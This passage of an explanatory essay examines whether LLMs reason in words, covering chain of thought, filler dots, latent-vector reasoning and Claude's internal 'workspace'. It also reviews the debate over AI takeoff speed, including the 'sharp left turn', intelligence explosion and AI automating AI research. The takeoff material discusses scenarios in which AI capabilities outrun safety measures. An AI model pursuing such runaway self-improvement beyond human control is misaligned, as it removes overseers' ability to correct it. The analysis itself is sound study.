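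Riley also predicted that an LLM could only remix existing knowledge, because it is limited to the vocabulary of its training data. If the proof credited to Sol is sound, that prediction is too strong, since nobody had written the proof down before. Riley could reply that the proof answers a question people had already posed, in terms they had already defined, and that he meant changes as deep as Einstein's. Stephen Downes agrees with Riley that language is for communication and that this limits LLMs, but says it doesn't limit neural networks in general.

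### Training on something other than language

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten say the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using versions of the tasks that need no words. They predict that the networks without language would do well at the kinds of things animals do, but would struggle with analogies, understanding other people's thoughts, and skills unrelated to survival. Nobody seems to have made this comparison with networks as large as today's LLMs.

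Researchers have done smaller experiments with artificial data. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Shiyang Zhang and colleagues trained language-model networks on rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule. They then tested how well the networks could learn reasoning puzzles and predict chess moves. Networks trained on complicated patterns did better than those trained on very regular ones. Data with no meaning can therefore teach a network something useful, provided the data has enough structure.

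Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on artificial strings of symbols with rules such as matching brackets, and then on English. It predicted text as accurately as a network trained only on English, with a third less training data. Some of what a network gains from language must therefore be a general skill at tracking structure, which it can learn from other sources. But the network still needed English to learn anything about the world, because the artificial strings contain no facts about it.

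The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University instead train models on text, pictures and video together from the start. They call text a "lossy compression of reality", meaning that it throws away detail that nobody can recover. Rothschild considers this loss the main advantage of text, because it removes what doesn't matter. But a robot that has to grip a wet glass needs some of the missing detail.

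## Do machines reason better in words?

An LLM can often solve a harder problem if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Maxwell Nye and colleagues called these steps a scratchpad in 2021, and Jason Wei and colleagues called them a chain of thought in 2022. Chain of thought is the closest thing machines have to language as software. A network's weights (the strengths of its connections) stay the same while it works on a problem, so if it does better when it writes, the improvement must come from the extra text.

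### Five cups

Nearly all LLMs are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and passes each one through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, a token can take in information from earlier tokens, but only from the layer below. A network with 60 layers does 60 rounds of processing before it produces the next token, however hard the question is. But each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the first layer can then use a result that took all 60 layers to work out.

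Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and somebody swaps two of them at a time.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| 2 and 3 | A D E C B |
| 4 and 5 | A D E B C |

A network that has to give the final order at once could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about log₂ n rounds for n swaps, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. But a fixed number of layers limits how many rounds the network can do, so it will fail when there are too many swaps. It may fail much sooner because it never learned this method.

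If the network writes down the order after each swap, it needs only the last order and the next swap to continue, so the thousandth swap is as easy as the first. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so five letters are enough to record the combined result of all earlier swaps. But one mistake carries into every later line. A network that gets each line right 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 swaps without a mistake.

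### How many steps does it take?

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what transformers can compute with different numbers of written steps. They use n for the length of the problem.

| Steps written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
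| About n | Every pattern-recognition problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, and possibly more |
| A polynomial number, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cups need a fixed amount of memory, so about n steps are enough. The proof shows that a transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, for each step it writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on steps, a transformer can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

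The claim that a transformer can't solve the cups without writing depends on an assumption that nobody has proved. A class called NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with log n. The five cups are one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ included them, the two classes would be the same. Most computer scientists believe they are different. (Five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem is this hard.)

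The proofs also describe slightly idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist without showing that training would find them. Because they concern problems of unlimited length, they can't be used to work out how many swaps a particular LLM can follow without writing anything down. They do explain why writing helps, but the writing doesn't have to be in a human language. A transformer can use any symbols that carry the result forward.

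### Dots instead of words

One way to separate the effect of the words from that of the extra processing is to replace the words with something meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small four-layer network to decide whether any three pairs of digits in a list added up to zero in each position, ignoring tens. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. The network was always right when a row of dots came before the answer, but its accuracy was low without them, even after five times as much training.

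The dots helped because the network could check different pairs at different dots at the same time. But it learned to do this only if its training included worked solutions that split into independent parts; solutions in which each step depended on the last were not enough.

Early commercial LLMs gained nothing from dots, but some recent ones benefit without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested the model DeepSeek V3 on problems such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?" It got 31 per cent right when it answered at once and 61 per cent with filler before the answer. Its score on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" rose from 54 to 72 per cent. Counting or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. The gains were much smaller on some other tasks, and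 another large model, Qwen 3, hardly benefited.

Brauer and her colleagues also looked at where the intermediate values appeared inside DeepSeek V3. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values were spread over more positions but appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered at once, which suggests that it was still doing its usual single pass.

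So part of the benefit of a chain of thought may not depend on its content. But dots can't replace a written record of the cups. The network produces the same dot whatever it has worked out, so the dot carries no result from the top layer back to the bottom. Pfau and colleagues note that even a polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer within TC⁰.

### Vectors instead of words

A network could also carry a result forward without turning it into a word. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, which feeds the vector, or list of numbers, computed at the network's top layer straight back in at the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers can hold far more.

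Hao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On school arithmetic, it got about 34 per cent right with vectors, 43 per cent with written steps and 17 per cent with neither. On logic puzzles that required planning several steps ahead, it did better with vectors, getting 97 per cent right compared with 78 per cent with written steps.

One explanation is that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, as the survey *The Latent Space* (2026) reports of Coconut, while a word commits the network to one. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since commitment makes exact calculation possible but risks an early mistake. A written "7" is still exactly 7 on the next line, whereas small errors in a vector can build up. However, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), which studies Coconut and a successor,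 cautions in its title against treating a visible pattern in these vectors as an explanation of how the model reasons.

Later systems combine text and vectors or drop the step-by-step order. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) describes a system that switches between them depending on how uncertain the model is. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), the model refines a whole set of vectors together before it answers. Other networks run the same layers several times, which also adds depth without generating text.

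Words are therefore not essential while a machine is reasoning, but they still matter in training. Coconut starts with solutions written in words and replaces them with vectors one step at a time, and the flow-matching model also learns from written solutions. Similarly, the people with aphasia who could still calculate had learned arithmetic with the help of words.

### Reasoning in two languages

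Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a correct answer and lets it write its reasoning in any way that helps. Some models that can write in both Chinese and English then start switching between them in the middle of a chain of thought. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder problems, but usually give the final answer in the language of the question.

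In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) restricted a model to one language, and its score on a set of mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. The restriction may have forced the model into wording it rarely produces, so the drop doesn't prove that mixing languages is better. But the team also trained a small program to predict whether a switch between languages would help or hurt. Using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.9 points, so at least some switches seem to be useful.

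Deliberately mixing languages can help too. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models to reason mostly in English but keep important terms in Korean, and they did better than models that reasoned in only one of the languages. One likely reason is that the models had learned more from English text, while the Korean terms kept their reasoning close to the question. A good stock of familiar expressions, from one language or several, may be what helps a model reason.

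### Words inside the network

LLMs also do some reasoning in several steps without writing anything. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and then recall its eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such unspoken steps in Anthropic's Claude models. They measured how a small change in the activity at one layer affects the activity at the last layer, for the current token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

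J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

Here h is the vector of activity, and J shows what a given pattern of activity usually leads to. The model's own output stage then converts this into a list of words that the current activity makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never says them.

In the spider example, the list included "spider". When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Similar swaps redirected the answer in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

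Many parts of the network can use the same pattern. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. But a lot of processing doesn't need these patterns. After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish.

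Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace theory of the brain, in which many separate systems share information through a common channel. Claude's channel has limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the channel at a time, and only one or two at any layer.

They also removed the ten strongest word patterns at each point across a range of layers. When the range was wide enough, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right, but it could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, removing the patterns did much less harm if the model wrote out its steps, apparently because it could write down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

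One objection is that researchers who look for words will find them. Gurnee and colleagues partly answer this by identifying the hidden steps in another way and splitting each one into a part made of word patterns and a remainder. Swapping the word-pattern part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, did so in 28 per cent, and this fell to 6 per cent when they stopped the remainder from affecting the word patterns.

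Their method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. It also can't show how the concepts are related. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what has eight of what, so the study is evidence of something like an internal vocabulary but not of an internal grammar. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though Brauer and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, got sensible results from the method on DeepSeek V3.

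### Is this how inner speech works?

These results make Dennett's virtual machine more believable. A network that does most of its work in parallel can carry out a long series of steps by writing words and reading them back. If the usual assumption about TC⁰ is right, writing also lets it solve problems it could not solve otherwise.

The word patterns inside Claude are weaker evidence about people. An LLM takes in mostly text and can act only by producing more of it, so words are a convenient format for passing information between its parts. People also see, move and handle things, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that human thought includes images and other wordless content. They predict that a model able to generate pictures might develop a visual part of its workspace.

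In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, see many parallels between Claude and the brain. But the brain keeps a thought going with loops of activity, which they consider a key difference. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass and gets something similar only by producing text and reading it back. A person, by contrast, can keep thinking about a problem without putting anything into words.

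Transformers and people also have nearly opposite weaknesses. A transformer can look back at anything earlier in its text but has a fixed number of layers, while a person can think for as long as necessary but can keep only three or four things in mind. Someone following the cups might silently repeat "A, D, E, B, C" to remember the order. A transformer has to write the order down because it would otherwise run out of layers.

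## What does the human case imply about the pace of machine intelligence?

Human evolution is the only known case of general intelligence arising without a designer, so people who forecast AI often refer to it. They use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some expect the takeoff to include a discontinuity, a jump in ability much larger than the earlier trend would predict. Others expect fast but steady improvement, and think the human case misleads people about this.

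### A short step from ape to human

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff. He argues that a chimpanzee has at least 95 per cent of a human's "brain tech" but far less than 10 per cent of a human's effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it favoured ancestors who were good at tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. Yet human brains can also design a nuclear power plant, which requires physics, metallurgy and other subjects those ancestors never needed. Yudkowsky infers that a small addition to an ape's brain brought gains in all these subjects at once, and that a small addition to an AI system could do the same.

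Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could behave like a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference in how many new neutrons each neutron produces determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. Suppose each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to an average of k new ones. If k is 0.999, a single neutron produces a chain of about 1,000 before the reaction dies out. If k is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations and keeps rising.

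In a 2021 sketch, he supposed that chimpanzees already have perception, concepts and memory, and that humans added a capacity for reflection. Language isn't central to his argument, but his view resembles the genetic version of the language hypothesis, with reflection in place of language as the capacity chimpanzees lack.

The figure of 95 per cent is not a measurement. The human cortex probably has nearly three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and several genes enlarged it at different times. The change was small compared with the difference in what the two species have built, but it may have been several additions rather than one.

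Yudkowsky still starts from the human case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. The power in the title of its first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", is intelligence in general. According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, the chapter also covers whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart something can get. If the ceiling were only slightly above human level, a jump could not take machines far past people.

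### Selecting for usefulness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published an influential reply in 2018. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), by Richard Ngo, quotes his argument that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so it would not be surprising if a few simple changes could make chimpanzees far better inventors. Natural selection would not have favored those changes early on, because it doesn't favor traits for their benefit to a species' distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on what they know.

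When selection targets one trait, other traits can change abruptly. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave the example of a physics student who turns to abstract algebra and learns it much faster than a beginner would. A graph of the student's ability would show a sudden jump in algebra but not in physics, yet this wouldn't mean that algebra can only be learned in jumps.

AI developers, by contrast, choose what is useful at every stage. If a simple change makes a system much better at many tasks, Christiano expects developers to find it early, while their systems are still weak in other ways. The first general systems would then be rather poor, and later ones would improve gradually.

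His "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. He defines it as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, which is closer to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

### Could developers miss something too?

Ngo thinks this reply depends on two claims: that culture would have been easy to produce in chimpanzees if evolution had selected for it, and that AI developers won't overlook anything comparable.

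Ngo considers three reasons why chimpanzees have so little culture. Culture may not be worth much until a species is good at other things, since poorly copied skills soon disappear. It may have been useful but hard to select for, because a speaker needs a listener, and a listener risks being deceived. Or the skills it requires, such as learning grammar, may be complicated in themselves. He gave these reasons rough probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 per cent. Only the second clearly supports Christiano. If culture depends on other abilities reaching a certain level, machines could also improve abruptly when they reach that level, whatever their developers are selecting for.

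On the other claim, Ngo points out that AI researchers have made large oversights before. Many lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in 1969. A good idea found late may also have a larger effect, because researchers can immediately apply it with far more computing power than existed when they missed it. Developers choose a network's training method and reward but don't design its inner workings, so if they reward whatever is easy to measure, they may produce general ability as a side effect, much as evolution did.

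Ngo gave the first claim a probability of about 50 per cent and the second about 30. If Christiano needs both, and they are independent, the chance that he is right about both is 15 per cent. But Ngo moved only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he wasn't sure that these were the right claims to argue about. Shah thought they weren't, because developers can be as clumsy as evolution and still make smooth progress if they keep judging their systems by how useful they are.

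Replying to Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and that progress might look somewhat different when people select for it. But he argued that if evolution could produce humans without aiming for them, then designs exist in which a small change brings a large and general gain, and they still exist when people select for usefulness.

He also argued that a slightly worse version of an invention can have a much smaller effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, used mostly familiar methods but still broke the trend in computer Go. No currency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep early AI from transforming the economy, so economic growth might give no warning of more advanced AI.

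Yudkowsky makes a good case that a jump is possible, but that doesn't show that one is likely. Developers might pass through many useful intermediate systems before they reach a design like the human one. Yudkowsky conceded that the training method behind today's networks follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did. But he thought that what the networks learned at that time was shallow, and he expected something deeper to follow.

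### If language was easy to acquire

Zhu's 2020 post is mainly about how many difficult discoveries general AI requires. He thinks people's abilities changed greatly when they mastered language, and that human brains are otherwise much like those of other animals, only larger. He also doubts that language was especially hard to acquire. Washoe the chimpanzee and Alex the parrot learned simple symbols that evolution had not prepared them for, and GPT-2 learned to write fluent stories with a general learning method. John von Neumann was an exceptionally gifted mathematician but had nearly the same genes as everyone else, so great differences in thinking don't seem to require a new kind of brain.

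If Zhu is right, researchers have fewer hard problems to solve and general AI may arrive sooner. It could still arrive gradually, because developers could spend years building larger and better systems after making the few necessary discoveries.

His examples from animals are weak, because trained apes learned words but little or no grammar. The success of LLMs since 2020 is much better evidence for his view, although they needed vastly more text than a child hears. He also has to explain why only one species has language if it is so easy to acquire. He suggests that the first species to master it takes over the planet before another can, or that language needs an unusual degree of trust because lying is so easy. The first suggestion doesn't explain why no small bird has even a simple language, since that probably wouldn't have enabled the bird to take over the planet.

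### Culture as a way around death

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, instead attributes the rapid rise in human ability to culture, which let people pass on part of what they had learned. (The "sharp left turn" is a sudden, general rise in a machine's abilities that safety measures fail to keep up with.) Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die, and their descendants inherit only slightly different genes.

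Pope illustrates the size of the effect by supposing that a brain changes in response to experience twice a second. That makes about 1.2 billion changes over a 20-year generation, while the genes change once. If culture keeps one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This assumes that one change in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection, and nobody knows how to compare the two, but Pope's point doesn't depend on the exact number.

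Pope argues that AI has no such reserve to release. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large network, rather than training billions, deleting them all and keeping only a small improvement to the next network's starting point. He says the human rise is no guide to AI if it had a cause that doesn't apply to AI.

Jan Kulveit replies in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that the human story is less certain than this. Many animals already pass on some of what they learn, for example when their young imitate them. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another animal do the same. Kulveit thinks that if passing on more knowledge had been so valuable, evolution should have taken advantage of it long before humans. But monkeys with these neurons are rather poor imitators, which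 weakens the argument.

Kulveit suggests that culture instead began a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread, varied and competed across many brains. Perhaps our ancestors could already learn a good deal from each other but had nothing very valuable to pass on. He imagines a 128-bit spell that, when repeated exactly, makes the speaker 50 per cent better at surviving and having children. A species already good at copying would gain nothing until somebody found the spell, and then a great deal at once. The real equivalent might have been fire, trade or a better way of communicating. Kulveit claims only that we know too little to rule out something similar in AI, not that this happened to our ancestors.

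*Chimps, Humans, and AI*, a 2020 essay by Magnus Vinding, draws the opposite conclusion from culture. Vinding thinks people took two steps that nobody can take again, from no symbolic language to a rich one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Machines can improve on our physics but can't repeat the step from no physics to some. He also points out that early humans took neither step all at once. Most of the gap between a chimpanzee and an engineer opened after people had human brains, so it is weak evidence of what a better brain would achieve by itself.

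Vinding uses chess to question how much room there is above human ability. On the usual rating scale, a beginner scores about 300 and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would score about 3,600, so the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But perfect play sets a limit in chess, and science has no known limit of that kind. It is also hard to rule out a third step. A chimpanzee could not have described language before it appeared, and people may be no better at imagining what might come after it.

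### What machines inherit and what they copy

People needed hundreds of thousands of years to build up the knowledge that LLMs absorb in a single training run. If cumulative culture explains most of the human advantage, LLMs have already largely gone through the machine equivalent of acquiring culture. Developers can still collect better data, but there is no second body of human knowledge of comparable size to add.

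A computer can copy a trained network's weights exactly, and the copy has all the same skills. No human culture has had this advantage. A person who spends 20 years becoming an expert can't hand that expertise to anyone else, so each student has to start again. In a model of how much a culture can keep, such as the one in which groups lose some techniques in every generation, copying weights corresponds to passing on skills without any loss.

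Copying a network doesn't by itself create knowledge. A thousand copies can do a thousand times the work, but at first they all know the same things. If each copy then learns something different, somebody has to combine what they learned, and simply adding the changed weights together can damage skills each copy had. Networks can also exchange text, as people do, or one network can learn from another's answers.

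Pope thinks that training each new model from scratch, as developers usually do, matters much less than losing a generation's knowledge when it dies, because each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or a ninth of the new model's total. Even perfect reuse would therefore save only about 11 per cent. If each model uses three times as much, the figure rises to 50 per cent, which is useful but far smaller than the gain that Pope attributes to culture.

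Any further gain from copying machines could therefore depend mainly on how many can work at once and how well they share what they find. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next large gains to come from this. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how they affected the whole economy.

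They call LLMs "the cultural ratchet made computationally active" and expect the future to be shaped by large groups of people and AI agents, in which the agents can copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. They reject the idea of a single mind improving itself until it surpasses everyone.

Their main evidence comes from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose chains of thought often read like a debate between people who question and correct each other. Models do this more when developers reward them only for correct answers, and encouraging it makes them more accurate. But every side of such a debate comes from the same weights, while people in a real group know different things. The comparison with institutions may still be right, but we can't infer from it how fast a society of machines would develop. Billions of agents that share discoveries instantly could improve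 much faster than human societies have.

### Why one success says little about difficulty

Zhu uses the human case as evidence that general intelligence is not too hard to produce. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a problem with this kind of evidence. Everyone who wonders how often human-level intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000.

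Only a species with language can ask how hard language was to acquire, so we can't tell from our ancestors' success alone whether acquiring it was easy or extremely unlikely.

Philosophers disagree about how far this objection goes. Suppose a million planets have animals as clever as apes, and language evolves on all of them if it evolves easily, but on only one if it is hard to evolve. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. Both hypotheses predict that such observers will find language on their own planet, so finding it doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses.

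The self-indication assumption makes a hypothesis more likely in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. If each planet with language has about the same number of observers, the odds shift by a factor of a million towards language being easy. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to the assumption because it favours easy intelligence on almost no evidence.

Other animals provide evidence less affected by this problem. We had to descend from a species with language, but our existence didn't depend on animals such as octopuses becoming intelligent. In slides for a talk, Shulman observes that octopuses, crows and elephants each became intelligent after their lines separated from a flatworm-like ancestor, so that level of intelligence seems fairly easy to evolve. The final step to human intelligence may also be easy, or it may be very hard. The shared ancestor may also have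 had an unusually good nervous system, which would make later intelligence look easier to evolve than it is. No other living species has evolved language independently, so this evidence doesn't settle how hard language was to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should still somewhat raise our confidence that human-level AI is possible, because it rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been extremely hard to produce. But they estimate that even a century of steadily faster computers would not be enough to simulate evolution by brute force, so engineers would have to avoid much of its waste, such as selection for better immune systems.

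LLMs have made this part of the debate less important, because they show directly that machines can learn language. But the selection effect still matters for any ability that people have and machines don't. We can't assume that such an ability will be easy to build just because evolution produced it once.

### How far should a forecast move?

Even if human ability did rise suddenly, a forecaster has to ask how likely that would have been if machine progress were going to be smooth. Suppose a sudden human rise has a probability of 0.8 if machine progress will jump and 0.4 if it won't. By Bayes' rule,

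odds of a jump afterwards = odds beforehand × 0.8/0.4.

The odds double, so a starting probability of 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) rises to 33 per cent (odds of 1 to 2). These numbers are only illustrations, but they show what the participants disagree about. Christiano in effect argues that the 0.4 is too low, because evolution could easily have produced a sudden rise even if developers will not. The last column shows the result with 0.7 instead.

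| Probability of a jump beforehand | Afterwards, with 0.8 and 0.4 | Afterwards, with 0.8 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 67% | 53% |

The calculation also assumes that human ability definitely rose suddenly, which is far from clear. With the first pair of numbers, a gradual rise has a probability of 0.2 if machines will jump and 0.6 if they won't. Learning that the human rise was gradual would therefore reduce a forecast of 20 per cent to about 8. Somebody who is 60 per cent sure that it was sudden should combine the two results:

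0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 8% ≈ 23%.

The human case then moves the forecast by only 3 percentage points. The shift could be much larger for someone who is sure about the archaeology and thinks evolution is a close guide to engineering, but neither belief has strong support.

### What each account predicts

The different explanations of human intelligence imply different things about AI, mainly because they disagree about what machines would need.

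| Account | What machines would need | Expected pace | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic version | A missing operation | Limited general ability until somebody finds it, then a jump | General ability grew over several years and through many changes |
| Cognitive-tool version | A language, and practice in reasoning with it | A large gain from learning language, then further gains from using it better | Writing out steps helps, but learning a language was not enough |
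| Cultural version | Human knowledge, and ways to add to it | A rapid gain while machines absorb it, then a pace set by how well they discover and share | Machines have absorbed much of it, and nobody knows how fast they will add to it |
| Capacity account | Larger networks and more computing power | Steady gains, with thresholds on particular tasks | Ability has risen with scale, but training methods changed too |

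None of these predictions is strict. A defender of the genetic version can say that machines still lack the missing operation, or that the transformer, introduced in 2017, already supplied it. Someone who favours the capacity account can say that a sudden jump in ability came from capacity passing a threshold. Only a prediction made in advance, naming a measure and a date, could test any of these accounts.

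### What the measurements show

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | METR time horizon | Epoch index |
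|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

Both measures have risen faster since 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values. The correction lowered them by up to 20 per cent, only about a third of a doubling.

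Epoch reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The rate has stayed close to that, with a rise of about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

The change in 2024 came at about the time that developers began to use reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought. This fits the idea that learning to reason in words makes a network more capable, although developers also increased computing power and improved their data. The rate of progress changed, but progress remained continuous. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so a model that can do 12-hour tasks should be followed a year later by one that can do 96-hour tasks, whereas a discontinuity would be a gain of that size in a much shorter time,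 such as two weeks.

So far, the record fits Christiano's expectation of smooth progress better than it fits Yudkowsky's view, though progress has been very fast. Learning language did not take machines straight from narrow skills to human-level ability in everything.

The measurements have serious limits. METR uses tasks mostly from software and related fields, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its measure can't show, then, whether the strongest models of late 2026 are still on the trend. Epoch's index has no natural unit, so equal rises in the score may not be equal rises in ability. An average of many tests can also hide a jump in one of them, such as the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from below 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in about six months.

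A steady trend also doesn't rule out a threshold that machines haven't reached. If engineers raised k in a nuclear pile by 0.001 a month, a graph of k would be a straight line before and after it passed 1, and the change would show only in the number of neutrons.

The most plausible threshold of this kind is the point at which AI can improve AI, which has little to do with apes. I. J. Good speculated in 1966 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the same possibility. Pope thinks that either this or AI systems that gather their own training data could cause a fast takeoff, though he expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans.

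In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and "led" does not mean that Claude completed it without help.

Steady automation could still have a sudden effect. Suppose AI could do a fraction f of all research instantly, while the rest took as long as before. Research would then go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. With 26 per cent automated, that is only about 1.35 times as fast. With 90 per cent it would be 10 times as fast, and with 99 per cent 100 times, unless something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, held it back.
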